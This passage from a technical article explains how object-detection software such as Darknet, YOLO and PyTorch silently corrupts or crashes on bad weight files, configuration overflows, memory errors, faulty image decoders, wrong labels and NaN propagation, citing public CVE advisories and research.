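| Safetensors | Stops | Cannot arise | Stops if the program compares shapes |
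| ONNX | Stops | Cannot arise | Cannot arise |

*Pretrained xresnet34 fails to load*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum, shows how PyTorch handles a mismatch. The stored array had 64 × 64 filters of 1 × 1 pixel, but the network needed filters of 3 × 3 pixels. PyTorch rejected the array and printed both shapes. The original Darknet loader would have read 36,864 numbers for that layer, where the file held 4,096, and then started reading the next layer 32,768 numbers too far into the file, with every later layer displaced by the same amount.

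PyTorch also rejects a bare Darknet file. In *UnpicklingError*, someone tried to load tiny YOLO weights from a file with a PyTorch extension, and PyTorch stopped at the first byte, which was zero. A Darknet file with major version 0 starts with that byte. Participants concluded that the file needed to be converted first.

Conversion can preserve an old mistake, however. Lucid's *YOLOv4 (CSPDarknet-53 + SPP + PAN)* offers Darknet's YOLOv4 weights as a safetensors file. It holds 64.4 million numbers in 245.85 megabytes, and the names and shapes add almost nothing to that size. If a converter started reading the Darknet file four bytes too early, it would write displaced numbers under the correct names and shapes, and every later program would accept them.

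PyTorch identifies weight arrays by name, which makes partial loading easier to handle. It normally stops with an error if any array is missing or unexpected. A programmer can relax this rule, and PyTorch then returns a list of the names that did not match. The program must check this list, because if no names match, PyTorch loads nothing and the model keeps its random weights. Even with the rule relaxed, an array with a matching name but the wrong shape causes an error.

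A program can also fail to load weights from a good file. In 2026, Ultralytics fixed a fault in its PyTorch-based software that could silently cause training to start without the pretrained weights. The fault did not depend on the file format.

PyTorch files can carry a separate risk because many use Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program opens the file. Ultralytics has added an optional setting that loads only the weights. In all of these formats, a program needs a checksum to detect a changed number inside an array of the right size, because the array's name and shape stay the same.

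## How memory errors change weights and intermediate results

Weights that load correctly can still change later because they share memory with the rest of the program's data. Numbers in the configuration file set the size of each block of that memory and, in some cases, where the program writes. Two entries added in August 2026 to the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, describe such settings that the maintained version of Darknet does not check.

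### Layer sizes that wrap to zero

When Darknet creates a convolutional layer, it multiplies settings from the configuration file to work out how many numbers to reserve memory for:

weights = (channels / groups) × filters × size × size

outputs = height × width × filters

Darknet calculates the number of outputs in a layer by multiplying its width, height and number of filters as 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. *CVE-2026-72852 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the example of a layer 256 wide and 256 high with 65,536 filters, which has 2³², or 4,294,967,296, outputs. The C++ language does not define what happens when such a product is too large, but in practice the program usually keeps only the last 32 binary digits. Here they are all zeros, so Darknet requests memory for zero outputs, although the layer needs about 17 gigabytes.

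A request for zero bytes does not fail. On most Linux systems, the standard C library, glibc, returns the address of a very small block. When the layer runs, Darknet recalculates the dimensions for its matrix multiplication, then reads and writes as if the block were large enough.

NVD describes what a demonstration file did in two builds of the program. In the first, AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses as the program runs, caught the matrix multiplication reading past the end of a block. In the second, an ordinary release build, the same file damaged glibc's records of which memory is in use, which indicates that the program also wrote out of bounds. glibc keeps those records between heap blocks, so an overrun reaches them before the next block's data.

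NVD does not report any changed detections. An overrun of many gigabytes is much more likely to cause a crash than a wrong box, because the program soon reaches memory that it does not own. A silent failure would need a much smaller overrun.

The same entry mentions a discrepancy that could produce one without any huge numbers. Some layers divide their channels into groups, and each filter uses only one group. When Darknet reserves memory, it divides the number of channels by the number of groups and then multiplies by the filter area, but when it runs the layer, it multiplies first. The order matters because integer division drops the remainder. With 10 channels, 4 groups and filters of 3 × 3, the first calculation gives 2 × 9 = 18 weights per filter and the second gives 90 / 4 = 22. Unless another check rejects such a layer, Darknet would start reading every filter after the first from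 the wrong place. Most of the numbers it read would still be trained weights, so the layer's activations would probably be wrong but finite. This follows from the two formulas, and NVD does not report a test of it.

Ordinary configurations stay far below the 32-bit limit. At 608 by 608 pixels, the first layer of YOLOv3 has 32 filters and 11.8 million outputs, about 1/180 of the number needed to overflow. But processing aerial photographs at 8,192 by 8,192 pixels would produce 2³¹ outputs, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. The count would wrap to a negative number, causing the program to request more memory than any computer has. The request would fail, and the program would most likely stop at start-up.

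### A layer number used without a check

Some layers take input from layers further back. A "shortcut" layer adds an earlier layer's output to the current one, and a "route" layer passes on the outputs of the layers it lists. The configuration file identifies these earlier layers by number, and Darknet uses the number as an index into an array with one entry per layer. According to *darknet through 6.0 Out-of-Bounds Read and Write via Unchecked Layer Index*, the security company VulnCheck's advisory for CVE-2026-81334, the program does not compare the number with the array's length, so a file that describes 24 layers can refer to layer 500.

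Darknet first reads the nonexistent layer's size from whatever is in memory at that position. It later uses the same index to set two of the layer's options, which writes a fixed one-byte value outside the array. VulnCheck reports that this reliably crashes Darknet and that whoever supplied the file determines where the value is written.

All of this happens before the program opens the weights file. If the byte landed among the weights, loading the file would normally replace it with the correct value. Anchors come only from the configuration file, so a damaged anchor could remain and give boxes the wrong shape. However, VulnCheck reports no changed box, and a crash is more likely.

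A check on the array's length would prevent the crash but miss a wrong number that is still in range. For example, YOLOv3's configuration file refers to layer 61 by number. If a user inserts a layer near the start of the network, the old layer 61 becomes layer 62, and the reference points to the old layer 60. The two layers' outputs are the same size, so the network would run with the wrong connection without reporting an error.

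### Whether fixes exist

VulnCheck's *darknet Integer Overflow in Convolutional Layer Buffer Sizing* rates the overflow 8.5 out of 10, with a high impact on data integrity and program availability. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81334* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the layer-number fault 6.9. VulnCheck rates that fault's impact on integrity as low and on availability as high. Both faults affect versions up to 6.0 and require a user to open a faulty file on their own computer. This is realistic, since people often download a configuration file together with the weights.

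The vulnerability tracker OffSeq listed no fixed version in *CVE-2026-72852* (2026) as of 18 November or in *CVE-2026-81334* (2026) as of 26 November, and neither listing reports an attack that used the fault. OffSeq advises users to avoid configuration files from untrusted sources until there is a fix. Both CVE entries name Hank.ai's GitHub repository, but Stéphane Charette explains that this repository immediately mirrors every change made to the one he maintains, so downloading Darknet from his does not avoid the faults.

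### Two arrays in one block

Freeing memory wrongly can change weights in a less obvious way, because the program never writes outside a block. For example, if a layer has 80 filters, its 80 biases fill a 320-byte block, which is also the size needed for the 80 class scores for one box.

1. The program loads the biases into the block.
2. Faulty code frees the block, but the layer keeps its address.
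3. While processing an image, the program requests 320 bytes for class scores, and the allocator returns the same block.
4. The program writes the scores there. Most of them are zero, because Darknet zeroes every score that does not exceed the confidence threshold.
5. On the next image, the layer reads those 80 scores as its biases.

The first four biases would be wrong even sooner, from step 2, because current versions of glibc use the first 16 bytes of a small freed block for their list of free blocks.

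The block's contents now depend on the previous image, so the detector could give different boxes for the same image. An engineer could check for this by running one image repeatedly with different images in between. Someone who tested each image in a fresh run of the program would get consistent results and might never notice the fault.

Freeing a block twice can also make two arrays share it, because the allocator's list of free blocks then contains the block twice and two later requests can receive the same address. Current versions of glibc detect the simplest form of this mistake and stop the program. They also usually stop a program that tries to free an address the allocator never issued.

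The size of a freed block also affects whether using it crashes the program. glibc obtains blocks above a size threshold directly from the operating system and returns them when the program frees them, so using the old address causes a crash. The threshold starts at 128 kilobytes, but glibc raises it as the program frees larger blocks, so using a large freed block does not always cause a crash. A layer's biases, scales, means and variances each take only four kilobytes even with 1,024 filters, so using one of these arrays after it is freed is more likely to fail silently than to cause a crash. A crash is more likely with the large arrays of weights.

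These outcomes are inferences from how the allocator works. The sequence above is one possible cause of the plausible but wrong weights that Bloomfield and colleagues warned about.

### Leaks

What a memory leak does to the detector once memory becomes scarce depends on the operating system.

If the computer can use its disk as extra memory, the program first slows down. According to *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* (2021), a graphics processor in an autonomous vehicle must handle 40 frames a second, which allows 25 milliseconds for each. During a half-second pause, the detector would miss 20 frames and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about seven metres. The boxes would be correct for the picture the detector had processed, but the scene would have changed. This failure is silent unless other software checks the age of each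 result.

When memory runs out, Linux usually kills a program to free some. That program may be the detector or another one the vehicle depends on. On other systems, or under stricter settings, the request for memory fails and the detector crashes or stops with an error message.

Graphics cards generally fail sooner, because ordinary requests for their memory do not fall back on the disk. When a request fails, CUDA returns an error code, which the program has to check. If the program ignores the code, the next calculation fails, and so does the step that copies the results back to the processor. The processor's memory would then still contain the results for the last successful frame, and the program could report those boxes repeatedly. This is an inference, as is the expectation that a leak is more likely to cause a crash or a delay.

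Short tests can easily miss slow leaks. A detector that loses one kilobyte per frame at 40 frames a second leaks only 72 megabytes in half an hour, but would fill eight gigabytes in a little over two days.

### Two frames in one input

A data race like the possible one in Bloomfield and colleagues' webcam buffer can mix parts of two frames. How often this happens depends on how long the program takes to copy each frame. A colour frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels is about 2.8 megabytes.

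Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second, each copy takes a third of a millisecond, and the two threads run independently. The copies would overlap for about one frame in 50, or roughly every two seconds. A car that crosses the picture in two seconds moves 21 pixels between frames, so its lower half would be shifted by that much in a mixed frame. The detector would most likely still find the car, perhaps with a slightly different box or score. A mixed frame should therefore usually have little effect, but the risk is greater for small or fast objects, or if the two frames are further apart in time.

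Races elsewhere in the program could do more damage. Darknet reserves one output block for each layer when it loads the network. If two threads use the same loaded network for different cameras at once, both write their activations to those blocks. One thread might calculate layer 9 for the first camera, and the other might replace the result before layer 10 reads it. The network would then finish processing the first camera's picture with activations from the second's, and could report objects that only the second camera could see. A check for NaN or extreme values would miss the error because all the numbers would be within their usual range.

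A race over the list of results is more likely to cause a crash. Suppose the old frame had twelve boxes and the new one has three. If a thread reads the new list but still uses the old count, it reads nine boxes past the end. The program might crash or report boxes made from unrelated data.

The effects of these races are inferred from how such programs arrange their memory.

### Memory on the graphics card

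A detector running on a graphics card uses copies of the weights stored in the card's memory. These copies stay there between images, so a single bad write can affect every later image until the program reloads the weights.

*Hacking Neural Networks* (2019) describes how image data could overflow its block of memory on the graphics card and overwrite the model. It recommends using CUDA's constant memory, which calculations on the card can read but not change, for whatever fits. Constant memory is only 64 kilobytes, enough for 16,384 weights of 32 bits each, while layer 12 of YOLOv2-tiny has 4.7 million weights.

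An overrun is less likely to stop the program when it happens on the graphics card than on the processor. On the processor, it often overwrites glibc's records, as it did in the Darknet demonstration, and glibc may then stop the program. PyTorch's allocator keeps its records for the card in the processor's memory, so an overrun on the card can damage only other data on the card. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) notes that the heap memory of different threads on the card is contiguous, so one thread's overflow can corrupt another's data.

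The card assigns memory in units called pages, and it reports an error if the program uses an address that isn't in any page. But a page can be as large as two megabytes and contain many small arrays, so a small overrun is more likely to cause a silent failure on the card than on the processor. This is also an inference, since neither text includes measurements of how often it happens.

Current software contains faults that could cause such overruns. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the operations that PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle run on graphics cards. It describes each operation's permitted settings as mathematical constraints, then solves them to generate test cases at the limits, where errors are most likely. It found 13 previously unknown bugs. *CuFuzz* (2026) reports out-of-bounds writes in several CUDA programs, including one for matrix multiplication, and warns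 that they could corrupt neighbouring data.

There is also evidence that software faults on the card can change a model. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Yanan Guo, Zhenkai Zhang and Jun Yang as showing that memory errors in CUDA programs let an attacker tamper with machine-learning models. But an attacker chooses which number to overwrite, whereas an accidental overrun may hit something unimportant.

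### Error-correcting memory

Many computers and graphics cards can use error-correcting code, or ECC, which stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two, but it can fail when three or more are wrong. Graphics cards with GDDR memory, the type in most desktop and workstation cards, commonly leave ECC off by default. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes that cloud customers can also turn it off. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) found that turning ECC on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% on one workstation card, the Nvidia A6000, and took up about 6.5% of its memory.

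ECC does not help against any of the programming faults described so far, because it checks that the memory returns what the program wrote. If a faulty program writes a wrong weight, the card calculates check bits that match it, and later reads find no error.

### What a changed weight did in experiments

The clearest measurements of changed weights in a card's memory come from research on Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which reading some rows of memory very rapidly can make cells in nearby rows lose their charge, flipping bits. A detector's code does not cause this, but the experiments show how changing a stored weight affects a running network.

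In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested four sections of memory on each of three Nvidia GPUs, with ECC off, for 30 hours per section. They found eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on the A100 or a laptop's RTX 3080. They then used four of the flips against five image classification networks running in PyTorch with 16-bit weights. For each flip and network, they made 50 attempts and reported the worst result. Before each attempt, they moved the network to a random new position in memory so that the flip hit a different weight.

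| Bit that flipped | Effect on the weight | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit, first flip | 65,536 times larger | 71.26% | 0.08% |
| Highest exponent bit, second flip | 65,536 times larger | 71.26% | 0.09% |
| Lowest fraction bit | At most 0.1% larger | 71.26% | 71.24% |
| Seventh-lowest fraction bit | At most 6.25% larger | 71.26% | 71.24% |

One wrong weight made the networks no more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes to choose from. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.01, for example, changes it to about 655.

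The damage depended on which weight was corrupted. With the first of the two exponent flips, the average relative loss of accuracy was 20% after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. These figures are based on the worst attempt up to that point, so they overstate the effect of a single random error.

Lin and colleagues also tried networks with 32-bit weights, the kind Darknet uses. None of their eight bit flips fell on the highest exponent bit, which limited the damage. That depended on where the flips happened to be on one card, so it does not mean that 32-bit weights are safer. A programming fault can also overwrite all 32 bits at once.

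In the experiment, one error caused a silent failure and another had almost no effect. PyTorch kept returning answers both times. But the networks were classifiers that give one label per picture, so the results don't show how many boxes a detector would lose or falsely add.

### Errors that ECC detects, and errors that it misses

ECC would have corrected the single-bit flips in the 2025 experiment, and Nvidia recommends it as the main defence against Rowhammer. The 2026 study *GPUThor* shows ECC is not always enough. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in the earlier work. At that rate, some groups of bits contain two or three errors.

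With ECC on, the A6000 produced 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, about one an hour, and one that it did not detect. Crashes were therefore far more common than silent corruption, because when this type of card detects an error it cannot correct, every running program stops until someone resets the card. Recovery in a cloud data centre can take up to 20 minutes.

However, Lin and colleagues found that the card kept calculating with the damaged data for about ten milliseconds after the error was detected, before it shut down. A fast detector might finish an image in that time, so a system that acts on each result immediately could receive one wrong set of boxes just before the shutdown. This effect on a detector is an inference, because Lin and colleagues used the delay to attack the computer's access controls and did not test a detector.

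Their attack flipped no bits on the newer cards they tested. Some server cards, including the A100, can also limit the shutdown to the program that used the damaged memory.

Memory errors without an attacker are much rarer. *RangeGuard* (2026), which proposes a form of error correction for neural networks, says they occur on a scale of days or months. Researchers make them happen faster by placing graphics processors in a beam of neutrons similar to those that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. The 2021 beam study on detected errors, whose tests represented more than two million years of normal operation, found that illegal memory accesses were among the more likely causes of hardware-detected failures. This fits the general pattern that a wrong address, unlike a wrong weight, tends to cause a crash.

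In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) used a neutron beam to test networks that included the YOLOv3 detector. Up to 61% of the errors were critical, and ECC did not effectively reduce them. A likely explanation is that neutrons also disturb the arithmetic circuits, which memory ECC does not protect.

They then tried to reproduce the beam results by corrupting values in software. YOLOv3's rate of wrong detections was 8.66 times higher in the beam than when they flipped single bits. More complex patterns of corruption brought the two rates close together. Out-of-bounds writes and shared blocks can also change many values at once, so tests that flip one bit at a time may underestimate their effect on a detector too.

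## Images, video and labels that are not checked

A detector reads its configuration and weights once, at start-up, but it decodes a new image for every detection. The images may come from a website's visitors or from a camera on a poor connection. Third-party libraries do most of the decoding.

### From a compressed file to an array

The maintained version of Darknet and Ultralytics' software both decode images with OpenCV. OpenCV uses separate libraries for many image formats, such as OpenJPEG for JPEG 2000, and usually decodes video with FFmpeg, a collection of audio and video decoders. Ultralytics uses Pillow, a Python image library, for formats that OpenCV cannot read. Older copies of Darknet can use stb_image. According to its header, stb_image 2.10 is mainly for game developers and others "who can avoid problematic images", which the operator of a public website cannot do.

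The program then has to rearrange the decoder's output. OpenCV stores each pixel's blue, green and red values side by side, in that order. According to Darknet's *image_opencv.cpp File Reference*, Darknet changes the order to red, green and blue. Its network also needs a separate grid for each colour. Debian's *yolo-image.cpp*, part of a small C++ version of YOLO, shows how a program does this. It moves the value for colour k in column i and row j

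from position k + 3i + 3wj

to position i + wj + whk

where w and h are the picture's width and height, and all counts start at zero. In a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, the green value in column 10 of row 2 moves from position 3,871 to position 308,490. Nothing in the array records the colour order, so a program that assumes the wrong one gets no error.

### Attacks through the decoder

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) showed early on what a faulty decoder can do in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*. They examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks for building and running neural networks. Caffe alone depended on 137 other libraries. They found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. All 15 were in supporting packages, not the frameworks' own code, and 11 were in OpenCV. The paper lists a crash or another loss of service as the likely result of 12, and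 a heap or integer overflow for the other three.

The researchers used a crafted sound file to hang a TensorFlow program that classifies city sounds. A loop in NumPy never ended when it received an empty list. They also used a crafted BMP image to take control of a computer running Caffe's sample image classifier. OpenCV had reserved a fixed amount of memory for the image's colour table but read the number of colours from the file without checking it.

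They did not demonstrate a changed classification. Another fault in the BMP decoder could write pixels outside the image's memory, and they argue that an attacker could use such a write to replace the network's answer. An attacker who took over the program could also skip some of the network's layers. Both attacks are plausible, but in a program that handles one image at a time, the decoder finishes before the network starts, so the network would normally replace the false answer with its own, while changes to the network's weights would last longer.

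Xiao and colleagues contrast these attacks with adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has adjusted to mislead the network. An adversarial image is a valid file, and the software decodes and processes it correctly. Updating OpenCV can stop an attack on the decoder but not an adversarial image, which would usually mislead a network with the same weights in any other program.

In 2025, GitHub Security Lab described such a fault in the JPEG 2000 reader of OpenCV 4.11.0. The code declared a pointer without giving it a value, and if it failed to read an image's header, it could still write to whatever address the pointer contained. That address depends on what the program did earlier, so the same file might be harmless in one program and damage memory in another.

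In the test, the program decoded five malformed images in a row. On the fifth, AddressSanitizer reported a write to a block of memory that the program had already freed. In a detector, that block might by then hold the network's weights. According to the advisory, an attacker might be able to run code this way, but the test showed only the invalid write and did not involve a neural network.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53644* (2025) rates the fault's severity 6.6 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53644* (2025) gives OpenCV 4.12.0 as the first corrected version and lists no known exploitation as of July 2025. Accepting only files whose names end in ".jpg" is not a reliable defence, because OpenCV chooses the decoder based on a file's contents.

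### Images that do not load

Ordinary damaged files are a more common problem than crafted ones. When OpenCV cannot read a file, it returns an empty result, which the calling program must check for. For example, a function in Roboflow's image-recognition software passes this result on unchecked, so later code has to check it.

In the log that Leprechault posted, one copy of Darknet treated a command-line option as the name of an image and printed "Cannot load image". It apparently kept running, because glibc then stopped it for trying to free an invalid pointer. One older version of Darknet appears to substitute a small blank image when it cannot load a file, and the detector would then most likely report no objects. In training, the substitution could do lasting damage, because the labels would still describe the objects in the missing image.

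YOLOv5 stops when it cannot read an image. A user on GitHub met this error with about 3,000 of 29,000 photographs, although the one he examined opened normally in a viewer. The current version from Ultralytics treats unreadable input in several ways:

| Unreadable input | Response | Message | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image file | Skips it | Warning | No result for that file |
| Frame in a live stream | Substitutes a black frame | Warning | Probably no objects |
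| Frame in a video file | Skips it | None | Later frame numbers are too low |
| Image during training | Stops | Error | No finished network |

Skipping a file is reasonable, but it leaves fewer results than files. A program that matches results to files by position would assign every result after the skipped file to the wrong image. The loader returns each image's file name, so the program can avoid this by matching by name.

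A damaged file may also load. If a JPEG file ends early, the widely used library libjpeg normally issues a warning and fills the missing part with flat grey. Given a half-downloaded photograph, a detector would find the objects in the top half and nothing in the grey area below.

Before training, Ultralytics checks each JPEG file for the two bytes that should end it. If they are missing but the Pillow library can still decode the image, Ultralytics overwrites the file with a new copy and reports that the image was restored. Pillow normally raises an error when an image is cut off partway, but it can be set to accept such images. The new file would then be a valid JPEG with a grey area, and nothing in it would show that part of the image had been lost.

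### Missing, black and late frames

The black frame in a live stream has the same size and source name as a real one, and the loader does not mark it, so the only warning that the stream is unresponsive is in the log. A program that counts people from the detector's output would record zero. It could catch most of these frames by checking whether every pixel is zero, because a working camera nearly always produces some noise, even in the dark.

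For video files, the frame counter in Ultralytics' loader skips frames that fail to decode. If a 30-frame-per-second recording has 30 unreadable frames near the start, times calculated from the counter would be one second early for the rest of the video.

Compressed video can also spread one error over many frames. Most frames in a typical video store only their differences from other frames, so damage to one can distort the picture until the next complete frame arrives. At 30 frames per second, with a complete frame every two seconds, one error could affect up to 60 frames. FFmpeg often partly hides the damage and returns the frame as usual, so the detector receives a distorted picture without an error message.

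Frames can also be correct but old. By default, Ultralytics' live loader keeps only the newest frame. With buffering on, it keeps up to 30 and processes the oldest first. If a detector handles 10 frames a second and the camera delivers 30, the queue fills and each new frame waits about three seconds. The boxes would fit the old frame but lag behind the scene, as they can when a memory leak causes delays.

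### Wrong colours, brightness and rotation

Programmers often load pictures themselves and pass them to the detector as arrays. Ultralytics assumes that a NumPy array has its colours in OpenCV's order. If the array was made from an image opened with Pillow, red and blue are swapped. The array still has the correct shape, so the software cannot detect the swap. The detector would probably still find most objects, but with different confidence scores, and it could confuse classes that differ mainly in colour. Passing the Pillow image directly avoids the mistake because Ultralytics then converts the colour order itself.

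The software also adjusts the number of channels in an image without showing a message. It repeats a grey channel three times and drops a transparency channel, which is normally what the user wants. But if a three-colour network receives an array from a five-band scientific camera, the software uses the first three bands, whatever they represent. An array with a height or width of zero causes an error.

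Images passed in as PyTorch arrays need values between 0 and 1. If the largest value is above 1, the software prints a warning and divides all the values by 255, as if they ran up to 255. Some resizing and sharpening methods can push a few pixels of a correctly scaled image slightly above 1, perhaps to 1.02. The division would then make the image almost black. The software takes the maximum over the whole batch, so one such pixel would darken every image in it.

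Images with 16 bits per colour can become very dark in Ultralytics, which keeps only the upper eight bits of each value. This works if the image uses the full 16-bit range, but some cameras store 12-bit measurements in 16-bit files without rescaling them. The brightest possible value in those files, 4,095, becomes 15 out of 255. Ultralytics prints no warning when this happens.

Xiao and colleagues noticed that frameworks and desktop image viewers sometimes read the same file differently, and warned that this could hide bad training data from the people who check it. For example, phones often store a portrait photograph sideways, with a tag that specifies how to rotate it. According to comments in Ultralytics' code, OpenCV ignored this tag in WebP files before version 5.0, so Ultralytics now rotates these images itself. Without that step, the network would train on a sideways picture with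 boxes that a person had drawn on an upright one.

### Boxes and class numbers in training

A YOLO label file has one line for each object, with a class number followed by the box's centre, width and height as fractions of the image's size. Before training, Ultralytics rejects coordinates above 1.01 or below −0.01, and any class number that is not a whole number or is too large for the list of classes. If one label fails these checks, the software ignores the whole image, including its correct labels, and prints a warning.

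The software checks the four coordinates separately, so a box centred at 0.95 with a width of 0.4 would pass, although its right edge is at 1.15, outside the picture.

The software treats a picture without a label file as empty, because people deliberately include pictures without objects. If someone misspells the name of a label file, the software therefore trains the network to find nothing in that picture. It does count such pictures as "backgrounds" in its summary.

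In *Out of bounds coordinates*, a forum thread about a fish detector, the software had ignored 1,067 of 1,163 training pictures. A reply suggested that the software was still reading old coordinates from a cache file. The rejected coordinates equal pixel positions divided by 640, the default training size, but the example picture was at least 1,556 pixels wide, so the user had probably divided by the wrong size.

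Some boxes with this mistake would still pass the check. One in the example was centred 471.5 pixels from the left, which became 0.74, but the correct value was 0.25 if the picture was 1,920 pixels wide. The software rejected the picture only because other boxes in it were out of range. Some of the 96 remaining pictures may therefore have had boxes in the wrong places. If all the labels fail, training stops with the message "No valid images found", as in *What is wrong with my training process*, which at least alerts the user.

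When a label's class number is too high, a copy of Darknet's training code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, marks the object's grid cell as occupied but leaves every class at zero, without a message. This would train the network to find an object there without assigning it a class. Darknet multiplies the object score by the class score, so similar objects would tend to fall below the confidence threshold. The code also doesn't check for negative class numbers, which can change unrelated entries in the training data.

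Neither check would catch most of the errors if someone numbered 80 classes from 1 to 80 instead of 0 to 79. Only the last class would be out of range. Each object in the other 79 classes would have a valid number that belonged to the next class in the list.

Wrong labels that pass affect the weights in the same way as correct ones. For each box, training compares the network's probability p for a class with the label y, which is 1 if the object belongs to that class and 0 if it doesn't. With the cost function that most YOLO versions use for classes, the push on the network's raw output is proportional to

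y − p

If the network gives a picture of a dog a 0.9 probability of being a dog, a correct label pushes the "dog" output up by 0.1 units, while a wrong label of "cat" pushes it down by 0.9 units. Training passes this push back through the layers and changes each weight a little.

Over many pictures, the pushes balance when p equals the share of dogs with the correct label. If 30% of the dogs have the wrong label and the network cannot tell which ones, its probability for a typical dog will settle near 0.7. If the object score is also 0.7, the box would score 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just below Darknet's default threshold of 0.5, and the output would not include the dog.

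Training on wrong labels produces a weights file that has the right length, contains ordinary numbers and would match its checksum. Correcting the labels afterwards does not repair the file, so someone has to retrain the network. Ultralytics provides a function that draws the labels on a training image, which would make a misplaced box or a wrong class name easy to see before training.

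## How invalid numbers pass through the network

Most of the wrong labels, pixels and weights described so far are ordinary numbers, and a network processes them like any others. NaN and infinity follow different rules. One NaN can turn every later result into NaN or disappear after one operation, and whether a box stays in the output can depend on how a programmer wrote one comparison.

### Where they come from

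A program that measures the overlap of two boxes with no area divides zero by zero, which gives NaN. A later copy of Darknet, hosted by DragonFly BSD, has another unguarded division in average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of activations with their average. The code adds up the values inside the picture and divides by how many there are. If the configuration file sets the padding to at least twice the window's size, the first window lies entirely outside the picture, so the code divides zero by zero.

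The exponential in the formula for box width can overflow to infinity. ncnn, a library for running networks on phones, uses the same formula as Darknet. The copy at DragonFly BSD (2021) then subtracts half the width from the centre to get the left edge and adds half to get the right edge, so an infinite width puts the edges at minus and plus infinity. Holocron, a Python library that includes YOLOv4, instead gets the right edge by adding the full width to the left edge. If the width is infinite, this adds infinity to minus infinity, which gives NaN. Holocron then clips coordinates to the picture's borders, which moves the left edge to the border but leaves the right edge as NaN. A working network should never produce a raw output large enough to overflow a 32-bit width, so something else has usually gone wrong first.

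A misaligned weights file can supply batch normalization with a negative variance, whose square root is NaN. The program adds a small constant before taking the square root, which can make a slightly negative variance positive and hide the error. Darknet's function for merging batch normalization into the weights adds 0.00001, while a Python copy of YOLOv7 on Hugging Face adds 0.0001. A variance of −0.00005 would therefore give NaN in the Darknet function and an ordinary number in the Python code.

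Many detectors use 16-bit numbers on graphics cards to save time and memory. These numbers have only five exponent bits, so the largest finite value is 65,504, and the exponential of anything above about 11 overflows. Duplicate removal can exceed this limit even when every box is correct. To process all classes at once, torchvision can shift the boxes of each class by a different distance, so that boxes of different classes never overlap. If the largest coordinate is 1,000, the shift is 1,001 pixels times the class number. For class 66 the shift is 66,066 pixels, which becomes infinity in 16 bits. Even where the shifted coordinates stay finite, from class 33 upwards neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 32 pixels apart, so an edge can move by up to 16 pixels. Detectron2, a detection library from Facebook, converts the boxes to 32 bits first because, according to a comment in its code, 16-bit numbers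 lack the range for this step.

### From one pixel to the whole grid

An ordinary photograph contains only whole numbers, but some scientific and aerial images use NaN for missing measurements. A 3 × 3 convolution calculates each result by multiplying the values of nine neighbouring pixels by weights and adding the products. If one pixel is NaN, every sum that includes it is also NaN, even if its weight is zero, because zero times NaN is NaN.

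The pixel contributes to nine sums, so nine positions are NaN after the first layer. Every further layer adds one position on each side. After L layers, the number of NaN positions is

(2L + 1)²

which is 25 after two layers, 49 after three and 441 after ten. The NaN also fills every channel from the first layer on, because each filter normally adds up all the channels of its input.

A NaN spreads faster, relative to the picture's size, in layers that shrink the picture. YOLOv3 halves the width and height five times, using convolutions that move two positions at a time. Counting through its layers for a 416 by 416 picture shows that a NaN in any pixel, even in a corner, reaches every cell of the coarsest output grid. The two finer grids use results from the same part of the network, so all 10,647 candidate boxes get NaN coordinates and scores.

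An infinite activation usually becomes NaN within a layer or two. The first convolution multiplies it by positive weights in some filters and negative weights in others, which gives infinities of both signs. The next convolution adds them together, and infinity minus infinity is NaN.

### Activation functions and pooling

After most convolutions, an activation function changes each number separately. Many YOLO networks, including the YOLOv7 copy, use leaky ReLU, which returns x if x is above zero and 0.1x otherwise. NaN is not above zero, so the function returns 0.1 times NaN, which is NaN.

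| Operation | Result for NaN | Result for plus infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | NaN | Infinity |
| Logistic function | NaN | 1 |
| Softmax over the classes | NaN for every class | NaN for every class |
| Average pooling | NaN | Infinity |
| Max pooling in Darknet's plain C code | The largest other value in the window | Infinity |

Plain ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and programmers write it in two ways that treat NaN differently. One returns x if x is above zero and returns zero otherwise, which turns NaN into zero. The other multiplies x by 1 if x is above zero and by 0 if it isn't, which leaves NaN unchanged.

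The logistic function turns infinity into an ordinary number. If the raw output for whether an object is present overflows to positive infinity, the object score is exactly 1, the highest possible. A check for invalid numbers at the end of the program would miss the overflow.

Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each window. The code in ROS's *maxpool_layer.c* starts with the lowest finite 32-bit floating-point number, about −3.4 × 10³⁸, and replaces it whenever it finds a larger value. NaN never counts as larger, so a window containing 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and NaN gives 0.7. If the NaN had replaced a correct value of 0.9, 0.7 would be the wrong result but would look normal.

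If every value in a pooling window is NaN, the result is the starting value, −3.4 × 10³⁸. A single NaN pixel is enough to cause this. One 3 × 3 convolution spreads it to a 3 × 3 square, which always covers exactly one of the separate 2 × 2 pooling windows completely. The pooled output contains no NaN, but one position in every channel now holds the starting value. The next convolutions multiply and add these large numbers, so they would probably overflow and produce NaN again.

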